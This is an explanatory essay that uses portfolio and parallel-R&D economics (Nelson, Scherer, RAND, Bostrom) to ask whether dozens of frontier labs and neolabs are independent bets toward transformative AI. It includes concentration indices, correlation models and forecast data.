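# Many AI Developers as a Portfolio of Bets: Diversification, Competition and the Path to Transformative AI

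## Who is trying to build transformative AI, and what a research portfolio is

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Dozens of companies are trying to build it. The best known are American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several Chinese companies are a few months behind them, and investors have recently put tens of billions of dollars into new labs, many of which have no product. One way to forecast progress is to treat these efforts as an investor treats a diversified portfolio. Most may fail, but one success is enough, and with dozens of attempts one success seems likely. This argument assumes that the efforts are separate bets, that they don't interfere with each other, that one success is enough, and that a failed effort loses only its own developer's money.

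### What would count as success

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from a grant-making organisation, the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the one that farming or industry once brought about. A more detailed version lists three kinds of system, any of which would probably qualify:

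- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that could perform the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive the transition itself

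Transformative AI is a broader category than artificial general intelligence, which must be able to do any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, which must far exceed humans in nearly every domain. A system that greatly sped up science could be transformative even if it were poor at everything else.

The breadth of the definition helps the portfolio argument, since more routes lead to success, but it also makes success harder to identify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared several such definitions and objected that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Portfolio arithmetic requires treating success as a yes-or-no event, which is a sharper distinction than the definition provides.

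An *effort* is one organisation's attempt to build transformative AI. An *approach* is a technical route that several efforts may share, such as scaling up language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Counting companies doesn't show how many approaches are being tried. Ten laboratories that all scale up language models are ten efforts but one approach, and if that approach cannot produce transformative AI, all ten will fall short. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, so that there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Sutskever has an interest in saying this, since his company attracts money by promising to be different. But his remark fits an observation in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many of the possible strategies for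 attacking a research problem are public knowledge. Rivals can therefore settle on the same strategy without talking to each other.

Two inputs matter to every approach. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute.

### The developers in December 2026

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the best existing level. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates how much compute five American labs had at the end of 2025. Its central estimates, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI.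 The order of the top two is uncertain, because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

The strongest Chinese labs mostly release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* ranked Alibaba's Qwen as the leading family in late 2025, with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai close behind. The engineer Sebastian Raschka has since tracked the gap between open and closed models on a fixed index. According to a Japanese summary of his work by HeadTopics (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026 with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. On its release day, the Kimi model matched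 a closed model that was 64 days old. Other major open models mostly lagged by two to six months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Neolabs are recently founded, research-first AI companies, often without a product. There is no agreed list of them. In January 2026 researchers and investors generally put the number "in the dozens", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that The Economist later counted 29 that had started up within two years and had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of them had a commercial offering. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the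 NeoLab* counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. Radical Ventures invests in such companies, and the longer period explains some of the difference, but the definition is also loose enough that both counts could be made in good faith.

Funding is unevenly spread among the labs. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about $8 billion, over a third of The Economist's total if that total includes SSI. Flapping Airplanes, a far less experienced lab, had 11 employees in January 2026, when it raised $180 million. It raised another $1 billion in the autumn, still with no product on the market, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. The table lists six of the best-funded neolabs. Its dates are median forecasts from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* of when each lab will first have a model that ranks among the top five on a recognised index,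 or that experts credibly judge to be of that class.

| Neolab | Best-known founder | Money raised | Median date for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | over $2 billion | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | October 2036 |
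| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | $1.2 billion | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | June 2039 |

The sums also come from FutureSearch, except Discovery Loop's, which is from EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Radical Ventures co-led that round. The forecasts are very uncertain, with SSI's ranging from November 2027 to July 2039. They also suit some labs badly, since an index of text models would barely measure the kind of system AMI Labs wants to build.

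FutureSearch concluded that if transformative AI arrives on the schedule the big labs expect, it will come from the big labs. Their lead in compute supports this. The highest forecast for any of the six neolabs is 0.9 gigawatts, for Thinking Machines at the end of 2028, less than half of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. The gap in research compute is smaller, as Sutskever told Patel, because the big labs spend much of their compute on serving customers. But Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, and that half is still slightly more than the best-equipped neolab is likely to have in total three years later. The better reason to count the neolabs is that several are betting that language models will stall. If that happens, a late start on another route would matter less.

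### How concentrated the field is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Take each firm's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 4 × 0.25² × 10,000 = 2,500 when four firms have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

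Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the index for developers of frontier models at about 490 in 2025, the equivalent of some 20 equal developers. That figure depends heavily on what is counted. It appears to rest on counts of releases, from a sample of 164 models of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a shorter list for the same year, with 95 "notable" models chosen for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. The United States had 50 of these models and China had 30. Among developers, OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Summing the squared shares of the twenty organisations in Stanford's chart gives an index of about 890, nearly double Akimitsu's.

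| Measure | Index | Equal-sized developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, 2025 (Akimitsu) | about 490 | 20 |
| Notable models released, 2025 (calculated from Stanford HAI) | about 890 | 11 |
| Usage on one routing platform, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Compute of five US labs, end of 2025 (calculated from Epoch AI) | about 2,200 | 4 to 5 |

The compute figure overstates concentration because it leaves out all other developers. Release counts understate it because they give a minor model the same weight as a major one. Anthropic, for example, accounts for only 7 of the 95 releases in Stanford's count, though its model led Raschka's index in December 2026. The lower rows of the table are probably a better guide to who might build transformative AI first, and they show a handful of leaders followed by a long tail of other developers.

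Another way to count developers is to set a threshold on training compute. Epoch AI identified 33 models, up to about mid-2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. They came from 12 developers. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is among the 12, although DeepSeek had by then released R1, a reasoning model that came only four months after OpenAI's first. Such a list can miss a serious contender partly because a developer with better algorithms needs less compute for the same result.

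None of these measures reflects whether the developers are taking different approaches. Twenty equal companies have the same index whether they all share one approach or each take a different one.

### Two kinds of portfolio

In finance, diversification means spreading money over many assets. Because the investor receives the average of their returns, diversification lowers risk without changing the expected return. Suppose an investor splits money equally among *n* assets whose returns are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how far returns stray from their expected value. The portfolio's standard deviation is then σ/√*n*, so four assets halve the risk and a hundred cut it to a tenth. Assets that rise and fall together reduce risk less.

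A research portfolio is a set of research projects with one goal, and its value depends mainly on its best result. Failed engine designs, for example, do not make the one that works run any worse. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich observed in *The Best Idea* that most organisations that innovate would rather have 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 21 merely good ones. The published version of their paper, *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, lists variance in quality among the factors that determine the best result, along with the number of ideas and their average quality. A research funder therefore has reason to want variance, which an investor in shares would accept a lower return to avoid.

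An example with three projects shows the difference between receiving the average result and using the best one. If every project is certain to score 50 out of 100, the average and the best are both 50. Suppose instead that the projects are independent gambles, each with an even chance of scoring 100 or 0. An investor who receives the average still expects 50, with a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 50 for a single gamble. Someone who can use the best result gets 100 unless all three projects fail, which happens one time in eight, so the expected best rises to 87.5 even though each project's expected score is still 50.

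If all three gambles rest on the same approach, and the approach works for everybody or for nobody, the expected best drops back to 50, and two of the three projects add nothing. Replacing one of them with a worse project can then help, if the new project follows a different approach. Suppose its chance of success is only one in four. The expected average falls to about 42, so the investor would reject the swap. But all three projects now fail only if both approaches fail, a chance of ½ × ¾ = ⅜, so the expected best rises to 62.5. This is the strongest reason to care about an unfashionable laboratory with poor odds.

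The idea of running rival projects side by side is old in military research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought the US Air Force had the clearest case for it when it sought a large technical advance, nobody could tell which alternative was best, and prototypes were cheap relative to the whole system. Transformative AI easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is more debatable. As of November 2025, training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Sutskever thinks a new idea can be proven on far less. He cites the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, because no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 chips. Patel objected that the field accepted the transformer only after it had kept working at increasingly large scales.

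The Air Force could choose its projects and use whichever one worked, but nobody holds the whole AI industry as a portfolio in that way. Some investors own pieces of several labs (Nvidia has backed both Anthropic and SSI), but most people who fund or staff one effort gain little when another succeeds. If anyone benefits from the best result regardless of which lab produces it, it is the world at large, which does not choose the projects.

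The same count of labs can therefore describe very different industries. If the labs are following separate routes, the industry is something like a research portfolio, and each new entrant adds a real chance of success. If nearly all of them are following the same route, it is closer to a race, in which more labs may bring success sooner but cannot help if that route doesn't lead to transformative AI. And if they learn from each other's papers, products and former employees as fast as they seem to, it may be better to think of them as one large research programme spread across several dozen companies, which shouldn't be counted as separate attempts.

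## The argument that many efforts make success likelier and sooner

The portfolio argument is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Many funded efforts aim at transformative AI.
2. Each has a real chance of succeeding by a given date.
3. The efforts are separate bets, so the failure of one has no bearing on whether another fails.
4. Running side by side does not lower each effort's chance.
5. One success is enough, and a failed effort costs only its own budget.

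If all five hold, success is likelier, and will probably come sooner, than the odds of any single effort suggest.

Adding a rival to the leading lab raises the chance of at least one success, provided the rival might succeed where the leader fails and doesn't get in the leader's way. If the leader has a 30% chance, the combined chance is then above 30%, but how far above is much harder to say. Ten efforts with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of only 10% if they all succeed or fail together, and 100% if they are like ten keys of which exactly one fits the lock. Independent efforts fall between these extremes.

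### The arithmetic of independent efforts

If each effort succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the efforts are independent, the chance that all *N* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

A similar calculation gives the waiting time. If an effort has the same small chance *h* of succeeding each year, it takes 1/*h* years on average. With *N* such efforts, the chance of at least one success per year is about *Nh*, so the expected wait for the first success falls to about 1/(*Nh*). The table's middle columns assume a 10% chance of success by some fixed date. The last column is a separate example that assumes a 2% chance per year.

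| Efforts | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last effort | Expected wait at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 50 years |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points | 10 years |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points | 5 years |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points | 2.5 years |

The argument is attractive because twenty efforts that are each unlikely to succeed can together make at least one success almost certain. But each new effort adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail. If each effort succeeds independently with probability *p*, the *n*th adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of at least one success.

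The waiting times are less reliable than the probabilities. A constant yearly chance means a lab founded last month is as likely to succeed this year as one that has worked for a decade. If every effort instead needs at least five years of groundwork before it has any chance, the expected wait is 5 + 1/(*Nh*) years. Twenty efforts then take 7.5 years on average instead of 2.5, and adding more labs cannot bring the average below five. The formula also assumes that every effort continues until one succeeds, but a neolab without a product may run out of money first.

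The diminishing gains limit how many efforts are worth funding. Suppose success is worth 100, each effort costs 5 and *p* is 10%. The seventh effort adds 5.3 percentage points to the chance of success, worth 5.3, and the eighth adds only 4.8. A funder maximizing expected surplus would therefore stop at seven, with a 52% chance of success and a surplus of about 17. If success were worth 1,000, the funder would stop at 29, with a 95% chance. Believers in transformative AI think the prize is enormous, so on these assumptions they have good reason to want many labs.

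The best number of efforts also rises as each one's chance of success falls, but only up to a point. With a prize of 1,000, the best number is 7 when each effort has a 50% chance, 29 at 10% and 69 at 1%. Below 0.5% it drops to zero, because even the first effort is no longer worth its cost.

Companies deciding for themselves whether to enter won't necessarily stop at the right number. Suppose the prize is again 100 and, if several efforts succeed, one of them wins it all at random. A new entrant counts its whole chance of winning, including cases in which another effort would have succeeded anyway, so entry stays profitable until there are 16 efforts. The chance of success rises to 81%, but research costs use up nearly all of the surplus. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple probability model. It finds that some duplication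 is justified because it makes success more likely, but that competition can produce too much of it, even when each firm does less research than is ideal.

Inventors seldom capture all the benefits of an invention, so the best number of efforts for society is usually larger than the most profitable number. The economist F. M. Scherer, who has studied parallel research since the 1960s, thinks the race to be first may bring the two numbers closer together. Nobody knows whether AI has too many or too few efforts by this standard, because that depends on the size of the prize and each effort's odds of success.

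### From fighter aircraft to research portfolios

The economics behind the argument came largely from RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Its researchers had noticed how badly plans for new weapons predicted what came out of development. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) drew on about fifty case studies of military projects. Of six fighter planes, four ended up with different engines from the ones planned, and three with quite different roles. Only one had both the technology and the role intended for it. Of 24 weapon systems begun after the Second World War, only three kept their first choice of engine.

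Klein concluded that development is mainly a way of learning which alternatives are good. If a developer can learn a lot early, backing the design that looks best on paper may be a mistake. Nelson therefore suggested that it might sometimes be worth developing several complete systems before choosing one to produce. When time mattered, the Air Force should run more projects in parallel and spend faster on each.

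A numerical example from Nelson's 1961 paper, which Scherer (2011) sets out in full in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, shows how this could even save money. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40% chance that the tests show the design is good, in which case completing it takes another 20 months and $50 million, and a 60% chance that they show it is poor, in which case completing it takes another 50 months and $100 million. After the tests, the Air Force completes only one design, choosing a good one if it has one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month until completion, the value Nelson put on delay.

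| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

In Nelson's Air Force example, developing two prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one, because the second makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a poor design. If delay is also given a monetary cost, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded more generally that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

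The example supports the AI argument less than it seems to. Every design in it works, so parallel projects affect only the cost and the date, whereas an AI effort may never succeed. The savings also depend on a single buyer who drops the losers after a cheap test. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of how project managers should make such choices, likewise assumes that parallel work continues until a clear choice is possible. Rival AI companies behave more like two manufacturers that each complete their own design. In the example, two such manufacturers would still have produced the first finished plane after 50.8 months on average, but at an expected cost of $180 million instead of $88 million.

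The atomic bomb is probably the most famous case of a government doing this deliberately. In 1942 the United States was backing five methods of producing the fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it carried four of them into production. According to Scherer, officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but less than a year later the government cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. Backing only the current favourites would have been risky. This is good evidence for trying different methods, though not for having many teams try the same one.

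### Trying one thing at a time

Nelson compared parallel projects only with a single project. Scherer pointed out that the Air Force could also have built one prototype, tested it, and started another only if the first was poor. Doing this up to three times lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but raises the expected time to 65.7 months. On Nelson's figures, this plan beats the parallel ones only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

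Scherer then looked at mixtures of the two strategies. In one calculation, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, roughly the odds when drug companies first screen molecules in animals. A success pays $25,000 a year until year 25, with future income discounted at 6% a year. The funder can run all the trials at once or spread them over two, three or four yearly rounds, stopping as soon as something works.

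| Rounds | Most trials the funder would run | Chance of eventual success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

Being able to stop early makes it worth planning more trials, which raises the chance of eventual success but delays it. Most of the extra profit comes from adding a second round, and further rounds add little. There is therefore some tradeoff between making success likelier and making it sooner. A funder who runs every trial at once gets the quickest result on average, but may give up with a lower total chance of success.

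The case for running projects one at a time is stronger if later projects can learn from earlier ones what to avoid, and weaker if projects can help each other while they are under way. An AI funder could, for example, wait to see whether language models stall before paying for alternatives. Waiting would save money if they don't stall, but would delay the alternatives by years if they do.

### When a few successes are worth far more than the rest

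Real innovations vary widely in value, but the argument so far has assumed that a success is worth the same whoever achieves it. In the samples Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of total profits. To see how this inequality affects the number of projects worth running, Scherer simulated throwing darts at boards of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. The mean payoff was $7,032, but the largest on each board averaged about $335,000, nearly half the average total value of a board.

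A thrower with perfect aim who paid $6,000 a throw would hit only the 22 or so payoffs worth more than that. Someone throwing at random at that price did best in the simulation with 50 throws. At $4,000 or less, it was worth making at least 100 throws, and at $8,000 the best number was 20. More trials are worthwhile when each one costs less, and a developer who cannot tell good projects from bad may need to run far more than one who can.

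The exact numbers are less reliable, however. The *n*th random throw is worth $7,032 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ on average, because it earns something only if no earlier throw hit the same payoff. At $6,000 a throw, 16 throws are worth making instead of 50, and at $8,000 none are. Scherer used 40 simulated boards, and the random throws happened to hit unusually many jackpots. Scherer acknowledges that the 20-throw runs were particularly lucky. If 40 complete boards are too few to show the right number of throws, a few years of results from AI labs are unlikely to show it either.

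The dartboard also adds up every different payoff that the darts hit. This assumption fits an industry that sells many products better than a contest with one prize. Whether it fits AI depends on how much value a second transformative system would add to the first. A near copy would add little, but if one system automates scientific research and another automates most office work, both may be worth a great deal.

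### Bostrom's version of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). The second chapter examines five possible paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, detailed computer emulation of a human brain, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom concludes that having many paths "should increase our confidence that we will eventually get there" and adds that "if one path turns out to be blocked, we can still progress."

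This claim is more modest than the one about AI companies. It concerns different technologies, which are more likely than companies using the same technology to fail for different reasons. It also has no deadline. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, lists the many paths as one of two reasons to consider superintelligence a serious possibility this century. The other is that intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. Neither reason gives a probability for any particular year.

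Even the modest version drew an objection in *SRG 4*, part of a 2014 online reading group on the book, where one commenter replied that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The commenter thought that organisations and enhanced humans would soon run into limits, which left only AI and brain emulation, and doubted even those. Bostrom's own assessments lend this some support. He considered brain–computer links an unlikely route, and expected enhancement and better organisations to produce only weak forms of superintelligence. He also suggested that work on brain emulation might yield a brain-inspired AI before it yielded an emulation, so the two main paths would partly merge. If the objection is right, having several paths helps less, but it still helps, because a second path raises the overall chance of success if it has any chance of working when the first is blocked.

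The claim that more effort brings success sooner needs its own evidence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and how fast it then improved. That finding is about technologies in general and predates the AI boom, but it is a reason not to assume that twenty funded labs will reach transformative AI twenty times as fast as one.

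### Are there really many efforts, and what would count as success?

The premise that many funded efforts exist is true if it means only that dozens of companies have money and say they are trying to build transformative AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) the goal of all AI companies. This is surely too broad, since many companies only sell tools built on other firms' models. Ambitious language is also easy to use and may help attract investors, so it is weak evidence that a lab has a plausible plan. A better test is whether the company is working on something that would be transformative if it worked, and has enough money to find out whether it does.

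TechRadar also complains that companies keep adjusting the definition of AGI to suit themselves. This is a problem for the arithmetic because having more labs also makes a false claim of success more likely. If each of 20 labs had a 2% chance of wrongly announcing AGI in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 33%. A forecaster who counted any company's announcement as success would therefore give higher odds as the number of labs grew, even if the technology did not improve. The forecasting site Metaculus asked *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* and resolved the question as "No".

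### Where the individual odds come from

The claim that each effort has a real chance is harder to check. A drug company can estimate a molecule's chance of success from thousands of earlier ones, but no lab has a record of building transformative AI from which to calculate a success rate. The available estimates are judgements, often of a slightly different quantity from the one used in the formula.

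The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. This kind of estimate suits the calculation because it gives one company's chance by a fixed date. But the traders were betting on an announcement, which depends partly on OpenAI's marketing and how it defines AGI.

Other forecasts concern who will be first. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters gave Google's parent Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By mid-2026, Alphabet had 33.1%, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, 26.4% to 21.6%. Because only one developer can be first, the probabilities for all developers add up to 100% however likely AGI is. It would therefore be a mistake to use 33.1% in the formula as Alphabet's chance of success by, for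 example, 2030.

It is possible to convert such shares into separate odds, but only by assuming the answer. Let *Q* be the chance that somebody succeeds by a certain date, and *s* one developer's share of the win. If the efforts are independent and their relative chances stay constant, that developer's own chance is

$$p = 1-(1-Q)^s$$

If *Q* is 50%, the mid-2026 shares give Alphabet a 20% chance of success, Anthropic 17%, OpenAI 14% and all other developers together 12%. Combining these four figures returns the 50% assumed at the start, so the calculation adds nothing. It can add something only when the odds for each lab come from evidence about that lab, not from a forecast for the whole industry.

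Most serious forecasts are for the industry, or for whichever company is ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its original model around an "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The evidence in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes Anthropic's revenue growth and a comparison of events with the group's earlier predictions. The group gives only a little weight to the views of company researchers who expect AI to automate AI research soon. Forecasts like these already reflect competition among several labs, so anyone who treats them as the odds for a single company and then raises them to account for the others counts the competition twice.

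The labs' chances also differ enormously. When they do, the formula multiplies each effort's own chance of failure instead of using an average:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose that by some date four leading labs each have a 15% chance of success and thirty neolabs each have a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one of the four leaders succeeds is 48%, and adding all thirty neolabs raises it only to 55%. These numbers are invented, but they fit a field in which a few companies own most of the computing power. In such a field, counting dozens of attempts can make success seem much likelier than it is.

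Small labs may have a better chance than 0.5%, though. *The Cutting Edge*, Lorell's RAND history of American jet fighters, found that experience mattered, but that the most dramatic breakthroughs came from secondary or marginal firms trying to compete with the leaders. The government paid for much of the fighter makers' research, so the parallel is loose. It fits best if the leaders' approach turns out to be a dead end. If that cut the four leaders' chances to 2% each and left the neolabs at 0.5%, the same thirty small companies would raise the total from 8% to 21%.

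## How many separate bets the industry is making

If ten labs each have a 10% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. The outcomes of labs that share an approach are not independent, because all of those labs will fail if the approach can't work.

### When every lab depends on one approach

A common-cause model separates that shared risk from each lab's own. Let *s* be the chance that a shared approach can produce transformative AI by some date, and *q* the chance that a given lab succeeds if it can. If the approach can work, the labs succeed or fail independently. If it can't, they all fail. With *N* labs,

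$$P(\text{at least one success}) = s\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5. Each lab's own chance is still 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, but ten labs have a 20% chance of at least one success instead of 65%. If the approach can work, ten labs are 99.9% likely to produce at least one success, compared with 50% for one lab, because only one has to execute well. But adding labs does not reduce the 80% chance that the approach itself cannot work.

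The effective number of bets is the number of independent efforts, each with the same individual chance *p*, that would give the same overall chance *P*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the ten labs, this is ln(0.80)/ln(0.90), or about 2.1 bets. Five labs amount to 2.0 bets, and a thousand would amount to only 2.1.

Each lab individually has a 10% chance in every row of the table, but the result depends on how that 10% is divided between the approach and the lab.

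| Chance the approach can work | Each lab's chance if it can | At least one success from ten labs | Effective bets | Next lab's chance after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 5.6 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 2.1 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1 | 0% |

A forecaster who knew only that each lab had a 10% chance could not tell which row applied, so good estimates for individual labs are not enough to calculate the industry's odds.

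The last column shows what one lab's failure implies for the others. In the third row, the first lab fails 90% of the time, and the approach could have worked in only a ninth of those cases. After one failure, the chance that the approach can work therefore drops from 20% to 11%, and the next lab's chance of success drops from 10% to 5.6%. After three failures, the next lab's chance is 1.5%. If the first lab succeeds instead, the next lab's chance rises to 50%. This reasoning applies only to labs that gave the approach a fair trial, since a lab that closes because its founders quarrelled provides little evidence about its technology.

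If the tenth lab instead follows an independent approach and also has a 10% chance, the total rises from 20% to 28%. A tenth lab on the shared approach added only 0.02 percentage points. Even an independent lab with a 1% chance would add 0.8 points, about forty times as much. A well-known example from medicine shows how much one minority effort can matter. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recounts that most researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. Work on a bacterial cause nearly stopped after an influential study seemed to rule it out, but the few researchers who continued turned out to be right.

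Sharing an approach concentrates the successes in fewer scenarios but leaves the average unchanged, at one lab in ten. When at least one lab succeeds, the average number of successes is 1.5 if the labs are independent and five if they share an approach. If a shared approach works, then, several developers would probably have transformative AI by the same date. The small gaps between today's leading models fit this pattern, since labs using the same working approach should reach similar results at similar times.

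### When only one approach can be right

Correlation can also be negative, which makes a group of labs worth more than the same number of independent bets. This happens when their approaches are competing answers to the same question, so evidence against one is evidence for the others.

Suppose exactly one of five approaches can work, each is equally likely to be the right one, and any lab that tries the right one has a 50% chance of success. Each lab again has a 10% chance overall. If ten labs all choose the same approach, at least one succeeds 20% of the time. If two labs try each approach, two are always working on the right one, and at least one of them succeeds 75% of the time. This is higher than the 65% for ten independent labs and equivalent to about 13 independent bets.

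Real approaches to AI probably don't exclude each other this neatly. Two might both work, which would weaken the negative correlation, or the one that works might be one nobody is considering. All of them could fail for a common reason, such as needing more computing power than anybody can afford. Some negative correlation is still plausible. For example, if language models stall because they learn too little about the physical world from text, that is a reason to think systems that learn from video are more likely to work.

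### What the labs have in common

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) trace how the leading labs arrived at their present products. They describe a handful of companies that use similar architectures and data, compete on the same benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and hire from one small pool of researchers. Anthropic, for instance, began when eight senior people left OpenAI, including Tom Brown, who had led the development of its GPT-3 model. Fletcher and Khan suggest that this movement of staff makes the labs' habits converge. They don't test this hypothesis, but there is little doubt that the labs share these inputs.

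The products also look similar in kind. Singer and Garzino Demo list recent flagship models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and every one is a single large general-purpose model. Singer and Garzino Demo would prefer teams of dissimilar models that work together. Those teams would still use transformers, so they would not be a separate bet if the transformer itself were the obstacle to transformative AI.

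Some developers build on another developer's model. A group that includes researchers at Fudan University built *Atria Dawn* (2026), a model for scientific research and engineering, on a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Atria Dawn beat all six models it was compared with, including Z.ai's own GLM 5.3, on five of 16 benchmarks. A count of developers would include this group separately, but its model would inherit any basic limitation of the one it was built on.

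Money and chips link even the labs that reject the mainstream. Sutskever's company, SSI, relied mainly on Google's chips until July 2026, when Nvidia invested in it and promised it ten times as much compute, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's parent, Alphabet, has also invested in SSI, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Nvidia and Alphabet's venture arm, GV, both back Flapping Airplanes. GV's *Better Wings* points out that backers of the incumbent labs are backing this challenger too.

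Shared investors are weaker evidence of similarity than shared staff or data. An investor who already owns part of a conventional lab has good reason to back a different approach. GV, for example, presents Flapping Airplanes as a bet against "scale orthodoxy". Common ownership may therefore make the labs' technology more varied while exposing them to the same financial trouble.

### Do different labs' models make the same mistakes?

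Researchers can measure similarity more directly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. Correct answers are less informative because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they work very differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more alike among more accurate models, even those from different companies. This weakens the portfolio argument, because the labs most likely to succeed have the most accurate models.

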